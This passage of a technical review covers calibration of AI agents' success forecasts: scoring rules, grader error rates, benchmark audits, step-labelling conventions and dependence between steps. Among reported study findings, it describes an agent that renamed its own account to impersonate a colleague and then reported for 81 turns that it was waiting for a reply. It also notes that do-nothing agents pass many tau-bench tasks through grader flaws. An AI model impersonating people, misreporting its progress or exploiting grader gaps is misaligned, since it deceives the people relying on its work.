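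The most complete option is to forecast the whole distribution of scores and use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1[S ≤ x])² dx

Here F(x) is the stated probability that the score will be at most x, and the bracket equals 1 if the actual score was at most x and 0 otherwise. At each x, the integrand is the Brier penalty for the event "the score is at most x", so the CRPS adds up the Brier penalties across all thresholds. It is strictly proper, and lower is better. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the CRPS equals the ordinary Brier score.

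In Gemini's Bank-World results, forecasting the full distribution of scores gives a lower (better) average CRPS than forecasting only the mean. If all 28 partial runs are treated as scoring 0.91, a forecaster who gives the true distribution (47.5% at 0, 14% at 0.91 and 38.5% at 1) has an average CRPS of 0.25. A forecaster who puts all the probability on the correct mean of 0.513 averages 0.49, because almost no run scores near the mean.

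The CRPS requires a forecast distribution, but the methods in the four studies compared earlier each produce a single number. It also uses the benchmark's scale, so it treats the difference between 0.9 and 1 as equal to the difference between 0 and 0.1, which poorly describes a bank transfer that lacks only its approval. For work like that, it makes more sense to forecast full completion and use the partial scores to describe the failures. *OSWorld 2.0* similarly uses completion as its primary measure. None of the three options helps with a run that stops before it has an outcome.

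### How a faulty grader distorts calibration

So far the grader has been correct by assumption. Suppose instead that it passes a share a of the runs that truly failed (the false-positive rate) and fails a share b of the runs that truly succeeded (the false-negative rate). A run with true success probability p then gets a recorded success with probability

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a grader passes a failed run with probability a = 0.10 and fails a successful run with probability b = 0.05. A run with a 0.9 chance of success then has a 0.865 chance of being graded a success, and a run with a 0.1 chance has a 0.185 chance. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 0.9 for half of the runs and 0.1 for the other half, the grader's mistakes raise the ECE from 0 to 0.06 and the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.138, and they lower the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.84. The 0.9 forecasts look too high and the 0.1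 forecasts look too low. The two kinds of grading error cancel only when the true probability is a/(a + b), here two thirds.

If a and b are known and the same for every run, the evaluator can reverse the formula and recover the true frequency from the recorded frequency q:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

Recalibrating the forecasts on the recorded outcomes trains the forecaster to predict the grader's decisions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) falls towards zero while the forecasts become worse estimates of real success.

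Both rates are hard to estimate from published audits, which usually start from recorded verdicts. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the failures the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. The 10.7% is the share of recorded failures that were really successes, whereas b is the share of real successes that the grader fails. Assuming no false positives, b is about 0.10 if half of all runs are recorded as successes and about 0.30 if only a fifth are. Dong and colleagues sampled no recorded successes, so their data can't be used to estimate a.

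The error rate also varied between benchmarks. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, a set of office tasks, but five false negatives among 23 failures on WebArena, a set of web tasks. Because the error rates differ, applying a single correction for a and b to a mixed set of tasks will overcorrect some forecasts and undercorrect others.

Using a second grader is only a partial check. In *Bank-World*, two models that graded the same single-turn runs agreed on full success 97.8% of the time, but as Rupawalla notes, agreement does not show that a grade is correct. In *TeamBench* (2026), three model judges assessed 285 runs. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when they could see the official grader's verdict and 0.07 when they could not.

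### What audits found and what developers repaired

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks against two requirements. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means the grader's verdict matches whether the agent actually succeeded. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

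In 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts an unchanged database as success. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, so its overall success rate is 38%, higher than the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o. This grading error distorts calibration more than random noise would, because it depends on what the agent did. A forecaster who sees an idle agent and sensibly gives it a 0.05 probability of success receives a Brier penalty of about 0.90 on each of these tasks.

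Other grading errors have made scores too high or too low. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, overstated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests varied too little. In the Chrome tasks of the original OSWorld, one agent's success rate came out 28 points too low because websites had changed since the developers wrote the checks. Grades that depend on live websites can also change when the output doesn't. When Huang and colleagues regraded the same saved outputs after 30 days, the mean score had fallen from 69.0% to 61.4%.

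Human audits of this kind are slow, so *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) uses language models as auditors. Its system, BenchGuard, compares each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment and reports contradictions. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. In one task, the instructions asked for chemical structures in a standard notation but the script looked for drug names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

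Five models together found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had corrected in a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks, for less than $15. The best single model found 13. The five models produced 383 reports, many of them duplicates or minor warnings, so a person still has to decide which defects are real. Corrections to ScienceAgentBench raised some agents' scores and lowered others', so earlier calibration results cannot be corrected by shifting them all in one direction.

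Researchers have corrected several benchmarks. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) lists two of these efforts. UTBoost adds tests to SWE-bench to catch incorrect code changes that used to pass, and ELT-Bench-Verified corrects the grading scripts of a data-engineering benchmark and drops unreliable reference values. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a reduced set of the τ-bench airline tasks, offered by a Princeton leaderboard, that leaves out 24 of the 50 tasks because of wrong answer keys, contradictions with the policy or unclear instructions. In March 2026 Barres and colleagues released τ³-Bench, which includes corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of them from an audit by Amazon. Cao counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks.

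The do-nothing problem seems to remain after these repairs. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (November 2026) tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks on runs already known to be correct or incorrect. The banking tasks first appeared in τ³-Bench, so the version they tested probably includes the corrections. On 23 airline tasks, a run that did nothing still received full marks. On 33 other tasks, the grader rejected an empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, such as a run with one required action missing or one value wrong. The graders caught only 53% of the near-misses on those 33 tasks, so *a* is close to one half for such runs.

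Some unreliable successes are graded correctly, though. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, re-examined 84 recorded passes on a set of professional tasks and found that only 19 cleared all of their checks. Some of the others were grading errors, including passes that the benchmark's own grader scored at zero when rerun on the saved output. But one check required the agent to get a similar result in five repeated runs, and a correctly graded pass can fail that check. If an agent succeeds once in five attempts, its success probability is 0.2. Its one success is still labelled correctly, and a good forecaster should expect to see such successes occasionally.

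Tests with known answers, like those in *Veritas*, are the most direct way to estimate a and b, because they start from the true outcome rather than the grader's verdict. Some developers now run them before release. *Back to Basics* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, tested its graders on correct recordings, on the same recordings cut just before the last required action, and on empty runs. A later human audit of real agent runs still found eight tasks with a faulty or unnecessary check. Zhang, Bai and colleagues kept only the 89 tasks on which the grader classified every test run correctly, and they caution that this shows only that the grader can handle the runs they built, not every run an agent might produce.

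## Labelling individual steps as right or wrong

Evaluators can check a finished booking against a reference database, but a single step usually has more than one right answer. For example, an agent can correctly ask for the travel date either before or after it looks up the reservation. A search that finds nothing looks like an error, but the agent may have had no better way to learn where to look. An agent can also make a real mistake and fix it before it causes harm. Step labels therefore depend on the convention evaluators choose for such cases, and that choice can change the result of a calibration test.

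### Four conventions on one trajectory

Suppose an agent in a text-based household simulation such as ALFWorld has ten steps to put a clean mug on a desk. The mug is dirty and in a closed drawer, but the agent does not know where it is. The shortest plan takes seven steps: go to the drawer, open it, take the mug, go to the sink, wash the mug, go to the desk and put the mug down.

An evaluator could use any of four standards to call a step right. The first, local correctness, requires that the step was sensible given what the agent knew at the time. The second requires that the step did not lengthen the shortest remaining plan, and the third, strict progress, requires that it shortened that plan. The fourth, success still possible, requires that some sequence of actions could still complete the task within the limit.

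| Step | Shortest plan afterwards | Steps left | Locally correct | Plan no longer than before | Strict progress | Success still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks on a shelf and finds nothing | 7 | 9 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 2–4. Goes to the drawer, opens it, takes the mug | 4 | 6 | right | right | right | right |
| 5. Carries the dirty mug to the desk | 4 | 5 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
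| 6. Puts it down | 5 | 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 7. Picks it up again to wash it | 4 | 3 | right | right | right | wrong |

The conventions agree only on steps 2 to 4 and step 6. The share of right steps is 5/7 for local correctness, 6/7 if the plan must not get longer, 4/7 for strict progress and 5/7 if success must remain possible. An agent that stated a confidence of 0.8 at every step would have a signed gap of −0.06 under the second convention and +0.23 under the third. The last convention also depends on the step limit. If the limit were eleven steps instead of ten, the same actions at steps 6 and 7 would both be right.

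Judging local correctness requires a judge and an agreed standard, but no knowledge of what happens later. The two conventions based on the plan require a planner that knows the full state of the world, including the contents of the drawer. The last convention depends on whether any successful continuation exists. Lin and colleagues note that nobody can observe this during a run, and that estimating it is essentially the problem a running forecast is meant to solve. The advantage of this convention is that a run succeeds exactly when all its steps are right.

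### Labels from people

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label all 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 trajectories. Five models produced the trajectories on 200 tasks, 50 tasks each from BFCL, τ²-bench, HotpotQA (questions that require several Wikipedia articles) and GAIA (research questions for a general assistant). A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little or unclear effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. For example, a request to a valid web address that returns an error gets 0, while repeating a failed action without changing anything gets −1. In the mug example, looking on the shelf would probably get 0, carrying the dirty mug to the desk −1, and picking it up again to wash it +1.

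Two annotators labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.767, which implies a chance agreement of about 53%.

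Fan and colleagues do not report which labels the annotators disagreed about. In pilot studies, the steps of GAIA and τ²-bench tasks were the most ambiguous, so the annotators received the official solutions, along with step labels from three language models, as references. A separate group then relabelled 100 trajectories without the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the references mostly made the work easier. But the five-point drop could also mean that the references pulled both annotators towards the same answers, so 89.1% may somewhat overstate agreement between people working unaided.

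Annotators also need a rule for steps that follow from an earlier mistake. Fan and colleagues label every later step that depends on the mistake as −1, until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated part of the task. This makes labels more consistent, but an agent that books the wrong flight because of a single misreading gets −1 for every step that depends on it, even if it makes no further mistakes. If it stated a confidence of 0.95 at each of those steps, its step confidence will look much worse than if only the misreading were labelled −1.

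The rule also matters in practice. Fan and colleagues used step labels from a model to help choose the best of eight attempts at each GAIA task. Dropping the rule lowered the success rate of the chosen attempts from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the labeller, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% with the version that does not reason at length. The percentages correspond to 53 tasks, so the success rate fell by seven tasks in the first case and rose by two in the second.

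Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, chose the opposite rule and tried to stop one early error from lowering the score of everything after it. Their process score uses a weighted checklist to rate how well the agent carried out the whole run, so it bears only indirectly on step labels. Two annotators assessed each of 106 web trajectories, and they agreed less about the process than about the outcome. Their kappa was 0.57 on whether the user's goal was achieved, 0.45 on whether the process was good, and 0.36 when Rosset and colleagues converted the checklist scores to a pass or fail at 0.8. The annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 runs and the process of 29, so the difference in agreement comes from few cases.

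Rosset and colleagues built an automatic verifier, which also agreed with people more on outcome than on process. Its kappa with people was 0.58 on outcome and 0.43 on process for those 106 runs, and 0.64 and 0.59 for another 140 that in-house experts had labelled. But on the 106 runs, two older verifiers agreed with people slightly more on process than on outcome (0.22 against 0.13, and 0.34 against 0.26).

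A narrower question can produce much higher agreement. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators whether each of 2,264 computer actions could be justified as serving the user's task and, if not, what kind of deviation it was. Agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The data probably also raised agreement, because one annotator had already removed uninformative actions such as waiting, and many of the bad actions came from successful attacks or from detours the researchers had inserted. Under this narrower question, inefficient or unsuccessful actions count as acceptable if they are genuine attempts. Carrying the dirty mug to the desk would probably count as acceptable, so the question cannot replace a label for correctness.

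Language models are cheaper than human labellers but make more mistakes. The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and correctly identified the first error in 65.8% of runs. On the longest quarter of trajectories, the models' accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points. The two models whose mistakes they examined in detail both gave +1 too often, especially to neutral steps. An evaluator who relied on such labels would overestimate how many steps were right, which would make overconfident agents look better calibrated than they are.

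### Labels from planners

In a simulated world, a program can replace the judge. ALFWorld comes with a hand-coded planner that works out the remaining plan from any state. Lin and colleagues used it to label every step of 512 episodes by Qwen3.5-9B and 416 by Llama-3.1-8B, each up to 50 steps long. By default, a step counts as right if the remaining plan does not get longer. The labels are exact in the sense that the planner always returns the same answer for the same state, and no annotator is needed.

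Planner-based labels also depend on how the planner defines progress. If a step is right only when it shortens the remaining plan, every search for the mug is labelled wrong, even if the agent has no other way to find it, because the planner already has access to its location. If a step is right as long as it doesn't lengthen the plan, carrying the dirty mug to the desk is labelled right, because the sink is just as close from there. A hand-coded planner may also miss a workable route and label steps along it as mistakes.

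With the more lenient label, about 96% of steps count as right, so always forecasting 0.96 gives a Brier score of 0.038, and a better forecaster can improve on that only slightly. The choice of label also affected what Lin and colleagues concluded about how errors spread. For Qwen, the correlation between a step being right and all earlier steps having been right was 0.04 with the lenient label and 0.40 with strict progress, on the same trajectories. They recommend reporting results for every convention.

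### Labels from repeated continuations

An evaluator can also restart the agent from the same history several times and count how often it succeeds. With K continuations and outcomes Y₁ to Y_K, the estimated probability of success at step t and its standard error are

p̂ₜ = (Y₁ + … + Y_K) / K

SE = √(pₜ(1 − pₜ) / K)

With ten continuations and a true probability of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/10), or about 0.16, so an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

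The result estimates how likely this particular agent is to succeed, not whether success is still possible. After step 5 in the example, a perfect planner could still finish in time, but an agent that has just forgotten to wash the mug might do so only one time in five. Converting the estimate into a yes-or-no label can introduce a further error. If the agent's true chance of success is 5%, all ten continuations will fail about 60% of the time, and an evaluator who then concluded that success was impossible would be wrong.

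One can judge the step itself by comparing the estimated chance of success before and after it. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes one such method, the process advantage verifier, which combines the estimated chance of success with the improvement that a second, reference model gains from the step. Differences are noisier than single estimates. If a step lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.5, running ten continuations from before the step and ten from after it gives the difference a standard error of 0.22, more than twice the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 for this one step takes about 200 continuations from each point.

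Continuations are better suited to testing a running forecast, because they estimate exactly the quantity it states. If the forecast is c, its expected squared distance from the estimate is

E[(c − p̂ₜ)²] = (c − pₜ)² + pₜ(1 − pₜ)/K

With K = 1, this is the ordinary expected Brier penalty. Using ten continuations instead of one reduces the second term to a tenth of its size, and that term does not depend on the forecaster's skill.

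*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of these labels on reasoning problems, lists further weaknesses. The estimates can be too pessimistic, causing a search to discard partial solutions that could have led to the right answer. A continuation can also reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, which gives credit to a bad step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out a more basic obstacle for agents, which is that nobody can unsend an email or easily restore a deleted file to try again. The method therefore needs an environment that the evaluator can reset, such as a simulated airline database, which usually rules out live websites.

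### Whether to label steps at all

Hathidara argues that local correctness is ill-defined because many paths can be valid, and labels every step with the outcome of its run instead of choosing a convention. These labels are enough to evaluate a running forecast, and using them avoids the disagreements above.

The argument that many actions are acceptable is weaker as a general case against step labels, because some actions are still wrong. A good labelling convention can accept two airline queries in either order and still reject an unnecessary database write. An evaluator can also estimate the agent's chance of success by continuing the trajectory repeatedly, and define an error as a step that lowers that chance. This definition needs no standard of local correctness and counts all valid paths as right, though the estimates are noisy.

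A run's outcome also doesn't show where the run went wrong, and labelling every step with that outcome hides differences between steps. In the data from Fan and colleagues, people judged 47% of the steps in failed τ²-bench runs and 64% of those in failed BFCL runs to be correct. They judged 8% of the steps in successful τ²-bench runs to be incorrect.

Lin and colleagues' step labels for ALFWorld show that, in episodes with at least one error, the first came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. In about 60% of these episodes, the agent repaired the damage enough for the remaining plan to return to its earlier length. But only 10% of episodes with an error succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama, whereas the published totals imply success rates of about 78% and 71% for episodes without one. Lin and colleagues blame the steps used for repairs, as with the mug that the agent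 picked up too late. Harder tasks probably account for part of the difference, since they also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. At the first error, the agents' average stated confidence in their action was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama.

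## Why accurate step confidence does not give accurate task confidence

Once an evaluator has chosen a convention for labelling steps, they can test whether an agent's step confidence is calibrated. Even if it is perfectly calibrated at every step, the agent's forecast for the task can be badly wrong. Multiplying the step confidences to get the probability that the whole run will succeed is valid only under conditions that agents rarely meet.

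### Right steps and finished tasks

In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025), a fine-tuned Llama model answered series of related questions about a text, averaging 13.5 questions per conversation. It answered 81.2% of the questions correctly but got every answer right in only 16.1% of conversations. A constant confidence of 0.81 would have been almost perfectly calibrated for single answers but about 65 percentage points too high for whole conversations. If errors had been independent, only about 6% of average-length conversations would have been free of mistakes. The actual share was higher probably because errors clustered in particular conversations, although short conversations, which are easier to get entirely right, also raise it.

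A run can also succeed despite a wrong step. On grade-school maths problems, the model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning in 60 of 879 cases. In one, it invented the ages of two people, which did not affect the answer because the question concerned only their sum.

A worse agent can even have higher step accuracy. Fan and colleagues had people label the steps of five agents. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on difficult tasks, so it had less time to make further mistakes.

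*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone judging each turn by what the agent believed might well call most of them reasonable.

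Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges and found a correlation of 0.81 between a model's accuracy at labelling steps and its accuracy at predicting outcomes. But this correlation is across judges, and it does not provide a way to convert an agent's step confidences into a probability of success. When Oh and colleagues averaged an agent's stated confidence over all its turns, the average predicted success on τ²-bench with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.69.

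### Two steps and one coin

Lin and colleagues use a two-step agent to illustrate the problem. Both steps must be right for the task to succeed. Suppose a single fair coin decides both steps, and both are right if it lands heads. Each step is right half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives a task confidence of 0.25, but the agent succeeds half the time. Now suppose that heads makes only the first step right and tails makes only the second step right. The step confidences are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the agent never succeeds.

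The size of the error depends on the correlation between the steps. Let Y₁ and Y₂ equal 1 if the corresponding step is right and 0 otherwise, with success rates p₁ and p₂. The product Y₁Y₂ equals 1 only when both steps are right, so its average is the probability we want, and the covariance is

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = P(both right) − p₁p₂

A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). The correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

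P(both right) = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each of two steps is right 90% of the time and the correlation between their outcomes is r = 0.5, the probability that both are right is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, while multiplying the step probabilities gives 0.81. Positive correlation makes the product too low because failures tend to occur in the same runs, which leaves more runs with no failure.

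*Beyond pass@1* (2026) presents a derivation for the opposite conclusion, that positively correlated errors make long tasks fail more often than independent errors would. It correctly shows that correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps, but a larger variance around the same mean does not imply that fewer runs are error-free. In the example of the coin that makes both steps right on heads, the paper's upper bound on the probability of success is about 0.29, while the true probability is 0.5.

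With only two reliable steps, the possible error is small, because if each step succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed in 80% to 90% of runs. The range widens quickly as steps are added. If each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, all twenty succeed in 36% of runs. Without independence, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 95%, depending on how the errors coincide.

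Replacing the product with a different summary doesn't solve this. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores a trajectory by its last, lowest or average step confidence. In both coin examples all three equal 0.5, which is correct for the example where the steps succeed together but wrong for the one where they never do. If every step must be right, a run can't succeed more often than its least reliable step, so using the minimum assumes that errors coincide as much as possible.

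### The product that is exact

There is a correct way to multiply. For a run of T steps,

P(all right) = P(Y₁ = 1) × P(Y₂ = 1 | Y₁ = 1) × … × P(Y_T = 1 | all earlier steps right)

This holds however the steps depend on one another. In the example with r = 0.5, the second step is right 95% of the time after a right first step and 45% of the time after a wrong one, so the probability that both steps are right is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. An agent that reports 0.9 confidence at the second step in both cases is calibrated, because those two rates average to 0.9 when weighted by how often each case occurs. But multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 gives 0.81, which is too low because the second factor should be 0.95.

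Lin and colleagues derive the difference between the conditional rate qₖ that belongs in the product and the overall rate pₖ at step k:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ · √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) · √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

Step k's accuracy in runs with no earlier errors differs from its accuracy across all runs, pₖ, by ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁). Here Rₖ₋₁ is the share of runs in which all earlier steps were right, and ρₖ is the correlation between step k being right and all earlier steps being right. The last factor grows as error-free runs become rare. With pₖ = 0.9 and a correlation of only 0.1, the difference is 0.01 when 90% of runs are still error-free and 0.06 when only 20% are.

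Estimating the conditional rates takes a lot of data. If 500 runs each have a 10% chance of a first error at every step, about 61 remain error-free after 20 steps and about seven after 40. During a live run, it may also be unclear whether the earlier steps were right.

Multiplying the steps' ordinary success rates is easier to justify when the steps are isolated from one another. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the success rate per step from a random sample of steps in a puzzle about moving disks, and uses it to predict performance on the full task. The error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks grew. The system splits the puzzle into single moves, so a mistake has fewer ways to affect later moves than in an agent that keeps working from its own history, although the stable error rate does not prove that the steps are independent.

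### Mistakes that an agent can repair

Even the exact product of the step probabilities equals the probability of task success only if a run succeeds exactly when every step is right. This assumption fails when an agent can recover from a wrong step, for example by retrying a failed search or putting back an object it picked up by mistake. A run can also fail with no wrong steps under a lenient convention, because the agent can use up its step limit on moves that neither help nor hurt. Defining a step as right if success is still possible avoids this mismatch.

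Studying only failed runs makes repair look rarer than it is, because it leaves out the runs that an agent rescued. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from multi-agent systems. In 31% of them, something flagged a deviation but no response removed the error.

Multiplying step confidences can also count work that the task does not require. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian et al., 2026) tested 19 models on subtasks that involve calls to simulated web services, both alone and in chains of up to 20. Multiplying the success rates for single subtasks predicted that 41% of the 20-subtask chains would succeed, but 74% did. For chains of two, the predicted and actual success rates were both 84%.

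Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the 33-point gap. First, a model that handles the early subtasks in one of the simulated environments tends to handle the later ones too, so success on the subtasks is positively dependent. Second, the grader checks only the final subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on, so an agent can pass without completing every subtask counted in the product. The study does not separate the two effects, so the gap can't be used as a measure of dependence.

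### Four questions in a row

Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which repair was impossible and every step had a clear label. They built each chain from four unrelated questions, either maths problems from GSM8K or trivia from TriviaQA, and counted it as successful only if all four answers were right. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 150 chains in each of four conditions, with the questions either in one shared context or in separate ones.

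| Condition | Answers right | Chains right | ECE, single answers | ECE, product | ECE, fitted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, shared context | 78.2% | 42.0% | 0.175 | 0.420 | 0.145 |
| GSM8K, separate contexts | 79.2% | 38.0% | 0.184 | 0.528 | 0.039 |
| TriviaQA, shared context | 74.0% | 29.3% | 0.159 | 0.361 | 0.132 |
| TriviaQA, separate contexts | 73.0% | 28.7% | 0.203 | 0.466 | 0.175 |

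Multiplying the stated step confidences more than doubled the calibration error in every condition, mainly because the model was overconfident at each step. For the maths chains in a shared context, the product of the stated confidences averaged 0.840, while the product of the actual step success rates was 0.372, so overconfidence raised the forecast by 0.468. The actual success rate for whole chains was 0.420. Dependence between the answers made this 0.048 higher than the product of the step success rates, which slightly reduced the forecast's error.

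The experiment is good evidence that small errors in step confidence compound, but it provides little evidence about dependence between errors in real agents. The questions were unrelated, and no answer relied on an earlier one. The correlation between errors was close to zero in three conditions and 0.089 in the shared maths chains (95% interval 0.023 to 0.159, not corrected for testing four conditions).

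The fitted forecast in the last column is a logistic regression on simple summaries of the four confidences, such as their mean, minimum and product. Lin and colleagues trained it on chain outcomes and tested it on other chains. It removed most of the error without modeling dependence, presumably because training on outcomes corrected for the model's overconfidence.

### Long runs in ALFWorld

To measure dependence in a setting where each action affects the next, Lin and colleagues used their planner-labelled episodes from the household simulation ALFWorld, which cover 134 games with a 50-step limit. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and the probability that it would complete the task. Qwen3.5-9B's 512 episodes averaged 33.5 steps, and 51.4% succeeded. Llama-3.1-8B's 416 episodes averaged 38.3 steps, and 31.7% succeeded. The researchers discarded another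 96 Llama episodes, in three batches of 32, because a planner call in each batch took more than two minutes. This may have removed some of the states that were hardest for the planner.

Each model played most games several times, so comparing runs of the same game can keep differences in difficulty between games from creating a correlation. The table gives the correlation between a step being right and all earlier steps having been right, with 95% intervals.

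| A step counts as right if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| it does not lengthen the remaining plan | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| the action is admissible in the game | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| it shortens the remaining plan | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

The lenient label in the first row shows little or no dependence, partly because nearly all steps count as right, which leaves little variation to correlate. Pooling all games raised the Qwen figure in that row from 0.035 to 0.079. The within-game figure is the better estimate of how errors spread, but shared difficulty distorts the product of step success rates just as much as spreading errors do.

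Even weak dependence between steps can make the product of step success rates inaccurate over a long run. With the lenient label, Qwen's product over 20 steps was 0.490, while the share of runs with no wrong step up to that point was 0.622. Over 50 steps the figures were 0.139 and 0.274, so the product was about half the observed share. These shares count error-free runs, not completed tasks, and apparently cover only the runs that lasted that long, since about 61% of all Qwen's episodes contained no wrong step.

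The two kinds of stated confidence were wrong in opposite directions on the same runs. Step confidence was too low at all 50 steps, and over the last ten it was below the rate of correct steps by 0.31 for Qwen and 0.13 for Llama. Over those ten steps, the running forecast was too high by 0.42 for Qwen and 0.83 for Llama. An evaluator who had tested only step confidence would have concluded that these agents were too cautious. That conclusion depends on the lenient label, because a stricter one would lower the rate of correct steps and might make step confidence too high.

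The product of the stated step confidences nevertheless did better than the running forecast. For Qwen, the product's AUROC for eventual success, across all steps, was 0.73, compared with 0.53 for the forecast. For Llama, the figures were 0.66 and 0.29. The product also had a lower Brier score for both models. However, the product shrinks with every step, and long runs in ALFWorld usually fail, so much of its advantage may come from the step count alone, and the result does not show that multiplying step confidences is a sound way to calculate a probability.

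### Choosing what to test

Step labels are the right target for diagnosing reasoning errors. In the 60 maths solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, the best scorer that Mavi and colleagues trained caught 60% of the flawed solutions when it scored each step and 37% when it scored the whole solution. A test against final answers would have counted all of these warnings as false alarms.

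The earliest mistake in a run may not be the one that decided the outcome. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive.

A forecast used to decide whether to trust a run has to be checked against the run's outcome. Step confidences can still serve as inputs to the forecast, as in the logistic regression on question chains, or in the method of Zhang and colleagues, which fits features of the whole trajectory directly to outcomes.

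## Scoring rules for a forecast that is updated during a run

A forecaster who updates a probability throughout a run may state thirty numbers before a single outcome arrives. To score them fairly, an evaluator first needs to define which number would have been right at each step. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define it as the probability of success given the history:

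pₜ = P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

Repeated continuations from the same history estimate the probability pₜ, with the agent, the distribution of tasks and the randomness of the tools held fixed. This probability depends on more than the task. It would change if a stronger model took over halfway, or if a supervisor began stopping runs that looked bad.

This probability can rise and fall. Suppose an agent handling the flight change has a 0.5 chance of success after reading the reservation, and its next message will reveal whether it has understood the cabin rule. If it has, the chance becomes 0.8, and if not, 0.2, with both equally likely. The average of the two is still 0.5, and this holds in general:

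E[pₜ₊₁ | hₜ] = pₜ

A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*. Forecasts should have this property because a forecaster who expects to be more confident after the next step already has reason to be more confident now.

If forecasts are correct, their average over a whole set of runs stays at the success rate from the first step to the last. In the software experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models' average forecasts rose as their runs went on. The researchers carried forward the last forecast of each finished run, so the average covers the same runs at every step. A sustained rise is therefore evidence of bad forecasting, even without checking the outcomes.

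### The Trajectory Proper Score

Raghu and colleagues propose scoring every forecast in a run against the final outcome with a strictly proper score S, then adding up the results with positive weights:

TPS = Σₜ wₜ S(cₜ, Y)

This is called the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS), and it is written as a reward, so higher is better. Reversing its sign makes it a penalty like the Brier and log scores, where lower is better.

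The proof that nothing beats the truth takes three steps, which are easiest to follow with the Brier score. First, fix a step and a history. The expected penalty is then the same as for a single forecast:

E[(cₜ − Y)² | hₜ] = pₜ(1 − pₜ) + (cₜ − pₜ)²

Second, average over all histories and add up the steps:

E[TPS] = Σₜ wₜ E[pₜ(1 − pₜ)] + Σₜ wₜ E[(cₜ − pₜ)²]

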